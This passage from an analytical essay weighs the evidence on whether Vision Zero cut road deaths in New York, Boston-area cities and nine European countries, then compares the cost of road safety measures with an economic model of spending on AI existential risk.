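The effect on deaths differed greatly by type of road user. According to Streetsblog USA, pedestrian deaths fell by 45% between 2013 and 2023, but total deaths fell by only 12%. The city counted 299 deaths in 2013, including 184 pedestrians, so these percentages imply that deaths among other road users rose by about 40%, from 115 to about 162. In 2023, 30 cyclists died, the most since 1999, and most of them were riding electric bikes.

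Using 2013 as the baseline makes the policy look better than it should, because unusually many pedestrians died that year. Streetsblog USA's *Five Things to Learn from NYC's Decade of Vision Zero Successes* (2024) cites an analysis by the campaign group Transportation Alternatives that found a smaller fall in pedestrian deaths, of 29%. Nationally, though, pedestrian deaths rose by 67% over the same period. Total traffic deaths in the city were 16% lower in the first ten years of Vision Zero than in the previous ten.

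Studies of particular changes suggest that the city's own work contributed. In 2014 its transport department compared injuries in the three years before and after it built some of its first protected cycle lanes. Crashes with injuries fell by 17% and pedestrian injuries by 22%. These lanes predate Vision Zero, and the department had no comparison group to rule out regression to the mean. Mammen, Shim and Weber later linked lower vehicle speeds to fewer crashes and injuries on individual streets.

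In 2024, Kacie Dragan and Sherry Glied ran a stronger test, using claims from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to compare New Yorkers with residents of the surrounding counties. After 2014, New York had 77.5 fewer traffic injuries a year per 100,000 people than expected from the trend in those counties. The benefit was largest for Black residents, but it reversed during the pandemic.

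The result for deaths was less equal. Transportation Alternatives found that they fell by 4% in mostly white neighbourhoods and rose by 13% in mostly Black ones, according to Route Fifty's *A decade in, pedestrian deaths dip under Vision Zero* (2024). The two findings are compatible, since one covers injuries among people on low incomes and the other covers deaths by where they happened. Injuries are also more numerous than deaths, which makes the injury comparison more reliable.

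Progress slowed after a change of mayor and the pandemic. A city law required 50 miles of new protected cycle lanes in 2023, but the city built about 32. Deaths have since fallen again, to 205 in 2025, below the previous record low of 206 in 2018.

New York City's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), the plan of its new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries within ten years. Mamdani has restarted stalled redesigns of several main roads and is lowering speed limits to 15 mph at up to 2,300 school sites. But the plan's first goal is to get dangerous drivers off the streets. Nearly half of the city's road deaths involve a driver with no valid licence, a past suspension or several convictions. Narrower streets would still slow these drivers, but the city evidently doesn't expect street design to be enough.

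### Boston, Cambridge and Somerville

The neighbouring Massachusetts cities of Boston, Cambridge and Somerville adopted Vision Zero in 2015, 2016 and 2017. In 2026 the LivableStreets Alliance, a local campaign group, reviewed about a decade of their crash data. StreetsblogMASS's *It’s Not Nothing* (2026) quotes one of the reviewers as concluding that "Vision Zero actually works", especially where a city keeps a consistent strategy.

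Somerville best supports this. It has had no fatal crashes since 2022, and serious crashes have fallen steadily for ten years. At Boston's rate, a city of about 81,000 people would average seven or eight deaths over three years, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Many of Somerville's most dangerous roads belong to the state, and city planners have spent years persuading state officials to slow them down. In 2024 the council passed a law requiring a citywide cycle network and safer crossings.

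Cambridge also put cycle lanes into law, in 2020, and has built much of a protected network. But it has no comprehensive plan for the fast, state-controlled riverside roads where many of its worst crashes happen.

Boston concentrated on the streets with the most injuries and successfully redesigned several of them, but the work then slowed. The city installed more than 600 speed humps in 2024 and fewer than two dozen in 2025, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *Disproportionate Impact of Pedestrian Fatalities on Older Adults and Environmental Justice Communities*. A city engineer warned colleagues in an internal email that stopping the installations would lead to speeding, StreetsblogMASS reported. Larger projects have also stalled, including some that faced little opposition.

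Boston's results are correspondingly weak, with 107 deaths in 2008–2012 and 106 in 2018–2022, while its population grew by 9%. StreetsblogMASS's *Older Adults, Non-White Neighborhoods Face Higher Risks of Traffic Violence in Mass* (2025) reported that deaths and incapacitating injuries over the previous two years had been the highest in a decade. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that all three cities have made meaningful progress. The increase came before the halt to speed humps, so it can't show that the halt made things worse.

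### American cities with and without Vision Zero

Most American cities that adopted Vision Zero have had results closer to Boston's than to Somerville's. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* used data from 2007 to 2019 to compare fatal crashes before and after 18 cities made the Vision Zero pledge between 2012 and 2016. Only New York and Chicago had statistically significant falls in fatal crashes, and Chicago's rate was rising again by the end of the study period. Five cities had statistically significant increases.

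Road deaths were rising in most large American cities, and comparing a city's deaths before and after its Vision Zero pledge can't show what would have happened without it. Of the 100 largest cities, 17 had adopted Vision Zero by 2016. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, deaths per 100,000 people rose by 15% in those 17 cities and by 40% in the other 83.

New York has a third of the 17 cities' combined population, so it strongly affects their average. In the other 16, the rate rose from 5.9 to 7.4, or by 26%. That is still better than 40%, but adopters also tended to be denser and richer than other cities. Once researchers allowed for density, income and the number of people driving to work, the remaining difference could have been chance (p = 0.11). The pledge may have helped a little, but these data aren't enough to confirm it.

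Campaigners can usually find two years that show an improvement. Streetsblog USA cites Orlando, where road deaths fell by nearly 40% between 2020 and 2024. But Orlando's death rate was 10% higher in 2018–2022 than in 2008–2012. The later rate, 14.3 per 100,000, was more than five times New York's.

*U.S. Vision Zero Cities* also found that deaths per person fell more, or rose less, in dense cities where many people walk or take public transport. The researchers then counted how often certain words appeared in each city's plan. Cities whose plans mentioned cyclists more often did better on cyclist deaths, and those that mentioned enforcement more often did worse on pedestrian deaths.

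The word counts are weak evidence against enforcement. A city may write about policing because it already has a problem with dangerous driving, and it may not do what its plan describes. The researchers also ran 36 tests, checking 12 terms against three kinds of death. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance.

### What the successful places had that others lacked

The clearest practical difference between cities is whether they can set their own speed limits. Helsinki has been able to lower limits across whole districts. New York needed permission from the state legislature to go from 30 to 25 mph, and got a law letting it go lower only in 2024. Californian cities were more constrained, because for decades state rules generally made them set limits close to the speed that 85% of drivers stayed below, so widespread speeding could raise the legal limit. Los Angeles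 promised zero deaths by 2025 under those rules, which the state began to relax only in 2022. The city's road death rate was 22% higher in 2018–2022 than in 2008–2012.

A city also has to change enough streets to affect its total. Sweden concentrated its median barriers on its busiest main roads. Redesigning a few of a city's worst streets can save lives there without noticeably changing the citywide figures if traffic stays fast everywhere else. This could plausibly explain Boston's record and New York's slow years. A poor citywide result therefore doesn't show that the redesigned streets failed.

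That much construction needs steady funding for longer than most politicians stay in office. Sweden's policy has survived several changes of government, while New Zealand's lasted four years and Boston's speed humps depended on one mayor. Cambridge and Somerville tried to protect their programs by passing laws, which make it harder for a new mayor to stop the work quietly. New York also had a law but still missed its target for cycle lanes.

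None of these differences proves what caused the results. Voters who will accept slow streets and pay to rebuild them probably live mostly in dense places where people already walk and take the train. Those places would have had fewer deaths anyway. Somerville's record would be more convincing if a sprawling city like Orlando had copied its programme and matched its results over several years.

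## Judging whether system design cut deaths faster than enforcement and education

On average, countries that redesigned their roads early have not cut road deaths faster than countries that relied mainly on policing. This doesn't rule out that design works better, because all of these countries did some of both. The early adopters also started with safer roads than most and have carried out only part of the Safe System.

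### What counts as adoption

In 2008 Sweden's parliament set a zero goal for suicide, modelled on Vision Zero for road traffic. According to *Is prevention of suicide worth less?*, which compares the value people put on preventing the two kinds of death, the number of suicides then stayed roughly constant, while road deaths fell by close to 50% under the traffic policy. Suicide and road crashes are very different problems, so the comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that adopting a zero goal does little without measures that work.

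Nævestad and colleagues reviewed 106 studies of Vision Zero and related policies and concluded that what authorities do often departs from the principles. Norway's first safety plan under Vision Zero, for 2002–2005, contained 95 measures, for example. The largest group, 38 measures, targeted road users through things like driver training and information campaigns (Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues, 2023, *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy*). In the plan for 2018–2021, only 5% of the measures were of a kind that evaluations had shown to prevent deaths or serious injuries, and 88% had unknown effects. These figures count every measure equally, whether it is a leaflet or a motorway. Still, Norway had some of the safest roads in the world while following plans that, on paper, resembled the older approach.

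Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, defined full compliance for speed limits, road design, road maintenance, vehicle safety and road users' obedience to traffic law. He estimated that full compliance in all five areas would cut Norwegian road deaths by a further 50 to 70%, a range he considers conservative. A cut of that size would reduce the 87 deaths of 2024 to between 26 and 44.

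Norway's results are therefore a test of a partly built Safe System. The estimate doesn't show what design alone could achieve, since getting everyone to obey the law is partly a job for the police. Defenders of the policy can also always blame a country's disappointing results on incomplete adoption. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure how much each country did. Some have started to treat adoption as a matter of degree. *Safe System maturity and Safe System readiness* (Nævestad and Sam, 2026), for example, compares three European and three African countries in this way.

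Researchers don't agree on which countries belong in which group. *Sustainable & Safe* (Welle, Sharpin and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the World Resources Institute and the World Bank, counts Spain as a Safe System country and cites its fall in deaths as evidence for the approach. But Spain's interior ministry gives much of the credit for that fall to penalty points.

### Nine countries over the same years

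The table compares the three early adopters with France and Spain, where enforcement accounted for most of the early fall in deaths, and with four other countries that had good records. The period starts in 2000, the last full year before Norway adopted Vision Zero, and ends in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. Of the four other countries, Britain had no national Vision Zero policy in these years. The other three are harder to classify, and Denmark in particular borrowed some of the same ideas. The calculations use official death counts.

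| Country | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2000 | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2019 | Yearly change in deaths, 2000–2010 | Yearly change in deaths, 2010–2019 | Yearly change in deaths, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early adopters** | | | | | |
| Sweden | 6.7 | 2.2 | −7.7% | −2.0% | −5.0% |
| Norway | 7.6 | 2.0 | −4.8% | −7.0% | −5.9% |
| Netherlands | 7.3 | 3.8 | −5.8% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| **Enforcement-led** | | | | | |
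| France | 13.8 | 5.0 | −6.9% | −2.3% | −4.7% |
| Spain | 14.4 | 3.7 | −8.1% | −3.8% | −6.1% |
| **Others** | | | | | |
| Britain | 6.0 | 2.7 | −5.9% | −0.6% | −3.4% |
| Denmark | 9.3 | 3.4 | −6.5% | −2.7% | −4.7% |
| Germany | 9.1 | 3.7 | −7.0% | −2.0% | −4.6% |
| Switzerland | 8.3 | 2.2 | −5.8% | −6.0% | −5.9% |

Deaths fell by an average of 4.6% a year in the early adopters, 5.4% in the two enforcement-led countries and 4.7% in the others. The rates varied much more within each group than between groups. Sweden's fall of 5.0% a year is slightly overstated because the country stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. Adding back 25 suicides would lower it to 4.5%.

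The ranking of individual countries depends on the period chosen. Norway had the slowest fall in deaths of the nine countries in the first decade and the fastest in the second. If the period starts in 1997 instead of 2000, Sweden's average fall drops to 4.0% a year, because its deaths rose between those years, while Germany's stays at 4.6%, level with Norway's. Swiss deaths rose from 187 in 2019 to 250 in 2024, so ending the period in 2024 lowers Switzerland's average from 5.9% to 3.5%. But the groups' averages remain close with that later end year, at 4.0% for the early adopters, 4.3% for the enforcement-led countries and 3.9% for the others.

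In absolute terms, death rates fell much more in the enforcement-led countries. Spain cut its rate by 10.7 deaths per 100,000 people and France by 8.8, compared with 4.5 in Sweden. But Sweden couldn't have matched Spain's cut, since it started at only 6.7 deaths per 100,000. Percentage falls avoid this problem but favour countries that still have easy gains to make.

A fairer comparison starts each country from the same level of risk. Sweden had 6.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2000, and Spain and France both reached roughly that rate in 2008. Over the next eleven years in each country, deaths fell by 5.5% a year in Sweden (or 4.8% with suicides added back), 5.0% in Spain and 2.5% in France. Spain therefore roughly kept pace with Sweden, but France did not. This comparison is still imperfect, because Spain's eleven years began with a severe recession, and Spain and France both had newer cars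 in 2008 than Sweden had in 2000.

### Direct tests

Few researchers have tested whether adopting the Safe System made deaths fall faster. Elvik and colleagues note that the Dutch evaluation of Sustainable Safety attributed much of the fall in deaths to road improvements but did not compare the yearly decline before and after adoption.

The most favourable formal test comes from Norway. Elvik and Nævestad (2023), in *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, turned the main elements of the approach into simple measurable quantities. They related these to the yearly number of people killed or seriously injured using negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The results broadly followed the patterns expected if the approach works.

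Elvik and Nævestad say that their models don't support a causal interpretation, though one would become plausible if other data sets showed the same patterns. Yet they conclude that adopting the Safe System "highly likely" made safety improve more than it otherwise would have. They may well be right, but their data come from one country, where roads, cars and driving habits all improved over the same years. Anything that rose steadily while deaths fell would tend to look effective in a regression like this, so their confidence must rest partly on other evidence that the individual measures work.

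Elvik and colleagues also scored Norway's five safety plans for quality and innovation. The scores rose from 19.9 for the first plan to 45.0 for the fifth, and plans with higher scores tended to coincide with larger falls in deaths and serious injuries. But the relationship was noisy, and five plans are too few to establish much.

Elvik found in a separate paper, *The development of a road safety policy index and its application*, that stronger road safety policy was associated with a larger decline in deaths and injuries. He has little doubt about the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain because at least three reasonable ways of calculating it gave different answers. We also can't use an index of policy as a whole to determine whether design contributed more than enforcement.

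#### The comparison of 53 countries

Supporters of the Safe System often cite an analysis by Welle and colleagues, who compared road deaths in 53 countries between 1994 and 2015. They concluded that Safe System countries had both the lowest death rates and the largest falls. Deaths per person fell by 55% in Sweden and by more than 50% in the Netherlands, and deaths in Spain fell by more than 60%.

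This is weak evidence about cause. The analysis plots each country's percentage fall against its death rate in 2015, with no adjustment for income, traffic or the safety of cars. The chart also highlights the top performers instead of marking which countries had adopted the approach. Anyone who looks for a Safe System in the top performers' policies will usually find one, because most rich countries had adopted some of its language by 2015. If Spain belongs in the enforcement group, the largest of the three falls supports enforcement instead of system design.

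Welle and colleagues also cite an average fall in road deaths of 42% between 2000 and 2013 across 32 countries, most of them rich. Over the same years, deaths fell by more than that in Sweden (56%), the Netherlands (51%) and Norway (45%), but also in Britain (50%), France (60%) and Spain (71%).

The American evidence is somewhat better, because the states share a federal government and have similar cars. Minnesota began a programme called Towards Zero Deaths in 2003, and its road deaths fell by 40.5% over the next ten years, compared with about 23% nationally. Idaho and Washington, which had similar programmes, also did better than states without one. But these programmes combined engineering with policing and education, so their results are better evidence for coordinated safety work than for design in particular. States that joined early may also have already been more committed to safety.

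#### Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands

*SUNflower* (Koornstra, Lynam and colleagues, 2002) examined why Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had the safest roads in the European Union. Researchers from all three countries compared drink-driving, seat belt use, local road improvements and main roads in detail, and tried to attribute the fall in deaths between 1980 and 2000 to particular measures.

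The study found that Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had reached similar levels of safety by working on the same broad problems, though their policies differed in detail. Britain had 7.28 deaths per billion kilometres driven by motor vehicles, slightly but significantly fewer than Sweden's 8.44 and the Netherlands' 8.48. The study covers only the first three years of Vision Zero, so it can't show whether the policy worked, but it does show that a country could have the safest roads in the world without it.

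Design seems to have contributed to Britain's success as well as policing. British engineers had been building forgiving junctions for decades without calling them part of a Safe System. Car occupants were safer in Britain than in Sweden or the Netherlands, and Koornstra and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Britain had more roundabouts and lower average speeds on its main roads between towns. Busier roads may also have helped. But pedestrians and motorcyclists were at greater risk in Britain than in the other two countries.

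#### Comparing Sweden with a synthetic Sweden

A synthetic control is a weighted average of other countries, chosen to follow the same path as Sweden before 1997. Its path after 1997 is an estimate of what would have happened in Sweden without Vision Zero. If Sₜ is Sweden's death rate in year t and Cⱼₜ is the rate in country j, the standard method chooses the weights wⱼ that minimise

Σₜ (Sₜ − Σⱼ wⱼCⱼₜ)²

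over the years before the policy. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Synthetic control works badly for Sweden because its roads were already so safe. Averaging the death rates of more dangerous countries can't produce a rate as low as Sweden's. Bonander, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis*, used data for Sweden and nine comparison countries from 1970 to 2015. With the standard method, Sweden had 1.39 fewer deaths per billion passenger-kilometres after 1997 than its synthetic version. But the method also did poorly at predicting Swedish figures from before 1997 when the researchers withheld them, so much of the apparent benefit of Vision Zero could be a gap that already existed.

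Bonander and colleagues then used a version that can extrapolate below the other countries' rates, and combined it with a model of the random variation in yearly deaths. This cut the typical prediction error from 2.88 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres to 0.52. The apparent benefit disappeared, and Sweden had 0.25 more deaths per billion passenger-kilometres than predicted, with a 95% interval from 3.56 fewer to 1.96 more.

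Sweden averaged about 4 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres over those years, so the interval covers everything from almost halving the death rate to doubling it. This method could easily have missed a 20% cut in deaths, which would have saved around 100 lives a year. The result is therefore a good reason to reject claims that the data prove a large effect, but it doesn't show that Vision Zero had no effect.

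An earlier analysis, by Bonander in 2021, had the same problem. mlsynth's *CSCM*, a documentation page for a statistical software package, reproduces the analysis. Sweden's death rate after the policy was 1.065 times the predicted rate, with a 95% interval from 0.644 to 1.760. The standard method built its "synthetic Sweden" entirely from Finland.

Bonander left out Britain, Norway and the Netherlands because they adopted similar policies, but Vision Zero also influenced Finland. The European Commission's *The evolution of road safety management for results* lists Finland, along with Denmark and Switzerland, among the countries whose strategies drew on Safe System ideas. If the comparison countries copied some of Sweden's measures, the method will underestimate what those measures achieved.

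Better cars cause the same problem, because devices that Swedes helped develop, such as seat belt reminders, also saved lives in the comparison countries. The method assumes no such spillover. It also averages the effect over 1997–2015, including the first six years, when Sweden had rebuilt few of its roads.

Adding up the results of individual projects would avoid national comparisons, but those estimates tend to err in the other direction. *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017), which uses New York as its main example, shows that comparing roads before and after Vision Zero work typically exaggerates the number of deaths prevented, because the way cities choose the roads leaves room for regression to the mean.

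### Other explanations for the falls

**The early adopters were already among the safest countries.** Sweden's death rate was already low by international standards in 1997, so critics are right to discount comparisons of current death rates as evidence for Vision Zero. Comparing percentage falls puts the safest countries at a disadvantage, as supporters point out, which makes Sweden's percentage fall more impressive.

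**Deaths were falling long before 1997.** Swedish road deaths peaked in 1965, according to the ITF's *Road Safety Report 2021*. They fell from about 1,310 that year to 541 in 1997, or by 2.7% a year, and have fallen by 3.4% a year since. The older approach achieved the larger absolute drop, with about 770 fewer deaths a year by 1997, compared with a further 338 by 2025. But it may not have kept working. Watson and Fleiter's history of road safety in four countries describes a dramatic decline from around 1970 that slowed in the 1990s and 2000s, which led governments to look for a new strategy.

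Cars improved everywhere, so Sweden and Norway would have had safer cars even without Vision Zero. The national comparisons partly allow for this, because drivers in Spain and Germany were buying similar cars. But better cars don't guarantee fewer deaths. American cars improved too, yet US road deaths rose by 20% between 2014 and 2024, from 32,744 to an estimated 39,345, according to *"They Don't Return Home"* (2025), an article carried by GHSA, the association of state road safety offices. Speed, vehicle size and how much people drive clearly matter as well.

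**Recessions reduce road deaths.** Some of the riskiest driving, such as young men's trips at night, seems to fall the most when the economy shrinks. Between 2007 and 2010, deaths fell by 44% in Sweden (38% with suicides added back), 37% in Britain and 35% in Spain. These countries had quite different safety policies, but all three had deep recessions. In Norway, where the recession was mild, deaths fell by only 11%. Norway has so few deaths that some of this difference could be chance, but the economy probably explains a good part of the fall in Sweden's best years.

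Over several decades, rising incomes increase road deaths in poorer countries, because people buy cars and motorcycles faster than governments can make the roads safe. This matters less for the nine countries in the table, which were all fairly rich by 2000.

**Medicine improved.** Faster ambulances and better trauma care can turn a death into a serious injury. If this were the main reason for the decline, deaths would have fallen while serious injuries hardly changed. In Norway, deaths fell by 69% and serious injuries by 51% between 2000 and 2019, although some of the fall in serious injuries reflects poorer reporting. Medicine could have contributed to the gap between the two figures, but lower speeds and stronger cars also make crashes less deadly, and nobody has separated these effects for Norway. Post-crash care is also one of the six pillars of the Safe System, so a government that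 improved its ambulance service as part of the policy could fairly claim some of the credit.

### Whether earlier institutions did most of the work

Kavi Bhalla, Dinesh Mohan and Brian O'Neill argue that the turning point in road safety came about thirty years before Vision Zero. They analysed death rates by age and sex in 20 high-income countries from 1955 to 2015, allowing for income, population density and urbanisation. Deaths began to fall in the late 1960s in countries with quite different incomes, and the fall remained after the researchers allowed for income. This contradicts many economists' assumption that countries start to make their roads safer once they become rich enough, which would have put the turning point at about the same income in each country. The fall was steepest among young children and the elderly.

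Their explanation is that governments changed how they thought about road safety and set up national agencies with the legal powers and money to regulate cars, improve roads and change driving habits on a large scale. On this view, Vision Zero was a late addition to a system that was already working, and the countries that adopted it did well because they had strong agencies to carry it out. It also implies that poorer countries needn't wait to become rich before creating such agencies.

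Most of the fall in Swedish road deaths since the peak came before Sweden adopted Vision Zero in 1997. Britain and Switzerland, which had capable institutions but no national Vision Zero policy in 2000, also reached very low death rates. This supports the view that capable institutions matter more than adopting Vision Zero, which would also explain why the policy achieved so little in American cities that lacked the power to set their own speed limits.

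But much of what the new agencies did was design, so the argument doesn't favour policing over design. The American agency under William Haddon, for example, required carmakers to fit safer equipment. The same governments also passed laws on drink-driving, seat belts and speed, so we can't tell from the late 1960s which kind of measure did more to cut deaths.

A strong agency isn't enough by itself either. The United States created one early and now has a far higher death rate than most rich countries. An institution set up around 1970 also can't easily explain why deaths began falling faster in Norway after 2001 but nearly stopped falling in Britain after 2010. What each government was doing at the time must have mattered. One possible reason for Britain's slowdown is that the government let its targets lapse, which fits Bhalla and his colleagues' emphasis on sustained management better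 than it fits a theory about barriers.

### The European and global totals

The European Union had 19,350 road deaths in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). At Sweden's death rate, it would have had about 8,600. The difference of more than 10,000 deaths a year shows how much safer European roads could be, but we can't attribute all of it to Vision Zero, because Sweden already had a much lower rate than most of Europe before it adopted the policy.

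Countries differ less in how fast road deaths have fallen than in their level of road deaths. EU deaths fell by about 33% between 2011 and 2025, from roughly 28,700. Over the same years they fell by 36% in Sweden and 37% in Norway, while Dutch deaths were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2011. So in the past fourteen years the pioneers have done little better at reducing deaths than the EU as a whole.

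Road deaths worldwide fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, or about 1.7% a year, compared with 2.8% in the EU, according to the WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). People added more than a billion motor vehicles to the roads over the same period, so deaths per vehicle must have fallen by much more than 21%. Most of the world's traffic is in countries with few median barriers and inconsistent enforcement, so the global fall is further evidence that deaths can decline under many policies. A country that cuts deaths by 20% in a decade and credits Vision Zero has to show that it did better than the global trend.

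### How strong a conclusion the evidence allows

The case against relying on education is strong. Randomised trials of driver training found little or no effect on crashes, and no country in the table cut its deaths substantially by persuasion alone. It is much harder to tell whether design or enforcement cut deaths faster.

Enforcement works sooner than system design. Road deaths in France fell sharply within about a year of the government's crackdown, while deaths in Sweden did not clearly fall until six years after its parliament voted for Vision Zero. For a country with about 14 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, as France and Spain had in 2000, policing speed, drink-driving and seat belt use is probably the fastest way to save lives.

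Design may have the advantage over a longer period, but the evidence is less clear than supporters suggest. A median barrier works without police present, but in Norway lower speeds, which result partly from enforcement, explain as much of the decline in deaths as road improvements do. Design also did not prevent a long stall in the Netherlands, similar to those in France and Spain.

I think Vision Zero probably saved lives in Sweden and Norway, because it led both countries to build road features that prevent deaths wherever researchers have studied them closely. The national data are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. They don't support the stronger claim that countries that put design first cut deaths faster than countries that put enforcement first.

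A better test would compare regions within one country. Sweden rebuilt its main roads over more than twenty years, so some counties had barriers long before others, while drivers in every county faced the same laws and bought the same cars. Design would have far stronger support than national totals can give if deaths across each county's whole road network fell soon after its barriers went up, and not before.

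## What road safety spending has bought, and whether the figures carry over to AI

National death totals can't show how many lives Vision Zero saved, but it is easier to estimate what a single measure, such as a barrier or a police patrol, costs and roughly how many deaths it prevents. Road authorities need these estimates to choose between projects, and researchers have produced them for many road measures. Nobody has done the same for AI safety, although economists now need such figures to work out how much to spend on it.

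### What road measures cost

In the early 2000s, converting one of Sweden's 13-metre roads to a 2+1 road cost very roughly SEK 2 million per kilometre, a small fraction of the price of a motorway. The 13-metre roads had about one death a year for every 36 km. If a barrier prevents three-quarters of those deaths, converting 48 km saves one life a year. That conversion costs SEK 96 million and saves 20 lives over 20 years, or about SEK 5 million per life.

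Swedish planners at the time valued preventing a death at a little under SEK 20 million, so the conversions would have passed a cost-benefit test even if they had cost three times as much. The calculation leaves out the cost of repairing the cable, but also the serious injuries that the barrier prevents.

Weijermars and Wegman estimated that the benefits of ten years of Sustainable Safety in the Netherlands were nearly four times the costs. That ratio depends on their estimate that the measures prevented 300 to 400 deaths in 2007. If the measures prevented only half as many, as the earlier Dutch trend suggests, the benefits were still about twice the costs.

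Nævestad and colleagues report that the benefits of a large increase in traffic policing in Norway, in deaths and injuries prevented, would be worth more than the policing costs. Norway still has junctions that would suit a roundabout and roads that would suit a median barrier, but these projects have become very expensive for each casualty they prevent.

Comparisons like this depend on the period they cover. *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures* (Elvik, 2014) gives the net benefit of three Norwegian measures against speeding. The last column shows each benefit spread over the years it takes to arrive.

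| Measure | Net benefit, NOK million | Period | Net benefit per year, NOK million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance in every car | 9,786 | 18 years | 777 |
| Average-speed cameras | 1,265 | 10 years | about 160 |
| Police enforcement | 738 | 1 year | 738 |

Speed assistance and policing are almost equal per year, although speed assistance looks 13 times as good when their totals are compared. Policing works at once, whereas speed assistance would spread as Norwegians replace their cars, which takes about 18 years. The three benefits can't simply be added together, because police would have few speeders left to catch if every car kept to the limit.

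The results also depend on the value a government assigns to a life. The European Commission's *Promising road safety measures based on cost-benefit analyses* notes that European countries use very different values, so the same barrier could pass a cost-benefit test in one country and fail it in another.

A country may also get much less safety than its money could buy. Elvik (1999) compared five strategies for Norway, where about 300 people a year were then dying on the roads. He found that using every measure whose benefits exceeded its costs would prevent about 180 of those deaths, and that the country could reduce casualties without spending more. Fifteen years later he still considered Norwegian priorities inefficient. Authorities were almost as likely to treat a site with an unusually low accident rate as one with an unusually high rate.

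### Why each further life costs more

Elvik's road safety policy index combines historical statistics on how much Norway used ten safety measures. Nævestad and colleagues plot it against the number of people killed or seriously injured. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so each further reduction takes more effort than the last. They call this the paradox of road safety policy.

The cost per life saved rises partly because there are fewer deaths left to prevent. A measure that prevents 10% of deaths saves 30 lives a year when 300 people would otherwise die, but 9 when 90 would. If the measure's price stays the same, the cost per life saved more than triples.

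Sensible authorities also start where the danger is greatest. Suppose Sweden puts a barrier on a road with a tenth as many deaths per kilometre as the original roads, and has to widen it first, at SEK 10 million per kilometre. Each life saved would then cost SEK 240 million, 50 times as much as before.

The index measures how much Norway did, not how much it spent, so it is good evidence for the shape of the curve but not for prices. It also can't separate the effects of policy from those of everything else that improved over the same years.

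Overlap between measures flattens the curve further. In an analysis based on 236 deaths a year, Elvik found that the separate effects of Norway's best measures added up to 164 lives saved. Allowing for overlap reduced this to between 108 and 120. Adding up the separate estimates would therefore overstate the number of lives the programme could save by at least a third.

Even unlimited spending would not prevent every road death. Elvik and Høye (2018) estimated in *The potential for reducing the number of killed or seriously injured* that using 33 measures to the maximum would cut Norway's yearly road deaths from 106 to between 40 and 60. Nævestad and colleagues think 10 to 20 is possible in principle if governments also regulate the top speed, weight and front design of cars, but they consider zero impossible.

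### Whether pursuing zero could cost lives

Rune Elvik argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999) that Vision Zero could increase deaths overall if a country kept moving along this curve regardless of cost. The spending would leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger.

The argument depends on how much lost income leads to one death. Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi estimated in 1999 that the figure for the United States was about $15 million, or roughly SEK 125 million at the time. If the same figure held in Sweden, spending on the early barriers would have saved about 25 lives for every death it led to. The barrier on the quiet road, at SEK 240 million per life saved, would lead to about two deaths for every life it saved.

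Hansson and his co-authors doubt that safety spending causes deaths in this way, and there are other reasons to distrust the $15 million figure. Some of the link between income and health exists because sick people earn less. Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates fell when unemployment rose, although a temporary recession isn't the same as a permanent loss of income.

But the argument holds even if incomes don't affect health. If hospitals could save a life for SEK 20 million, a government that spends SEK 240 million to save one life on the quiet road could have saved 12 in hospitals. This is a good reason to stop short of zero deaths on some roads, whatever one thinks of weighing lives against money, but not to cut the budgets that Norway and Sweden actually had, since both countries still had plenty of cheaper measures left.

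### A model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what share of national income should go towards reducing the chance that AI kills everyone.

Jones starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies put on preventing a death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. He concedes that few people think this was the ideal amount to give up.

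In the model, the danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period. Until then, society spends a share s of its GDP every year on reducing it. The risk that remains is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(10s)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, which he sets at one half. The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, which he also sets at one half. The exponent 10s is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending one year's GDP therefore removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of the remainder, and so on. Elvik's index gives a similarly shaped curve.

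Society should keep spending to reduce the risk until the last dollar would do as much good if people consumed it instead. With Jones's baseline values, that means spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This spending figure counts only the benefit to people alive today. Also valuing one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5%.

Optimal spending depends heavily on ξ, the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. If that share is 20%, optimal spending drops to 7.2% of GDP, because the money achieves less. If the share is below about 15%, optimal spending is zero. At 80%, optimal spending is 12.5% of GDP, also below the baseline, because society removes most of the removable risk sooner.

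Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third. He drew ξ uniformly between 0 and 0.99, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the 8.1% partly reflects that range, and a more pessimistic one would lower it.

Applying the road figures to AI also assumes that returns diminish in the same way. On roads, the first money spent achieves the most because engineers can fix the worst places first. If making AI safe depends on solving one hard problem, half the necessary effort might achieve almost nothing, and a modest programme could be worse value than either a huge one or none.

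### Putting a road record into the model

Norway's road safety record is consistent with very different values of ξ, even though it is one of the best documented.

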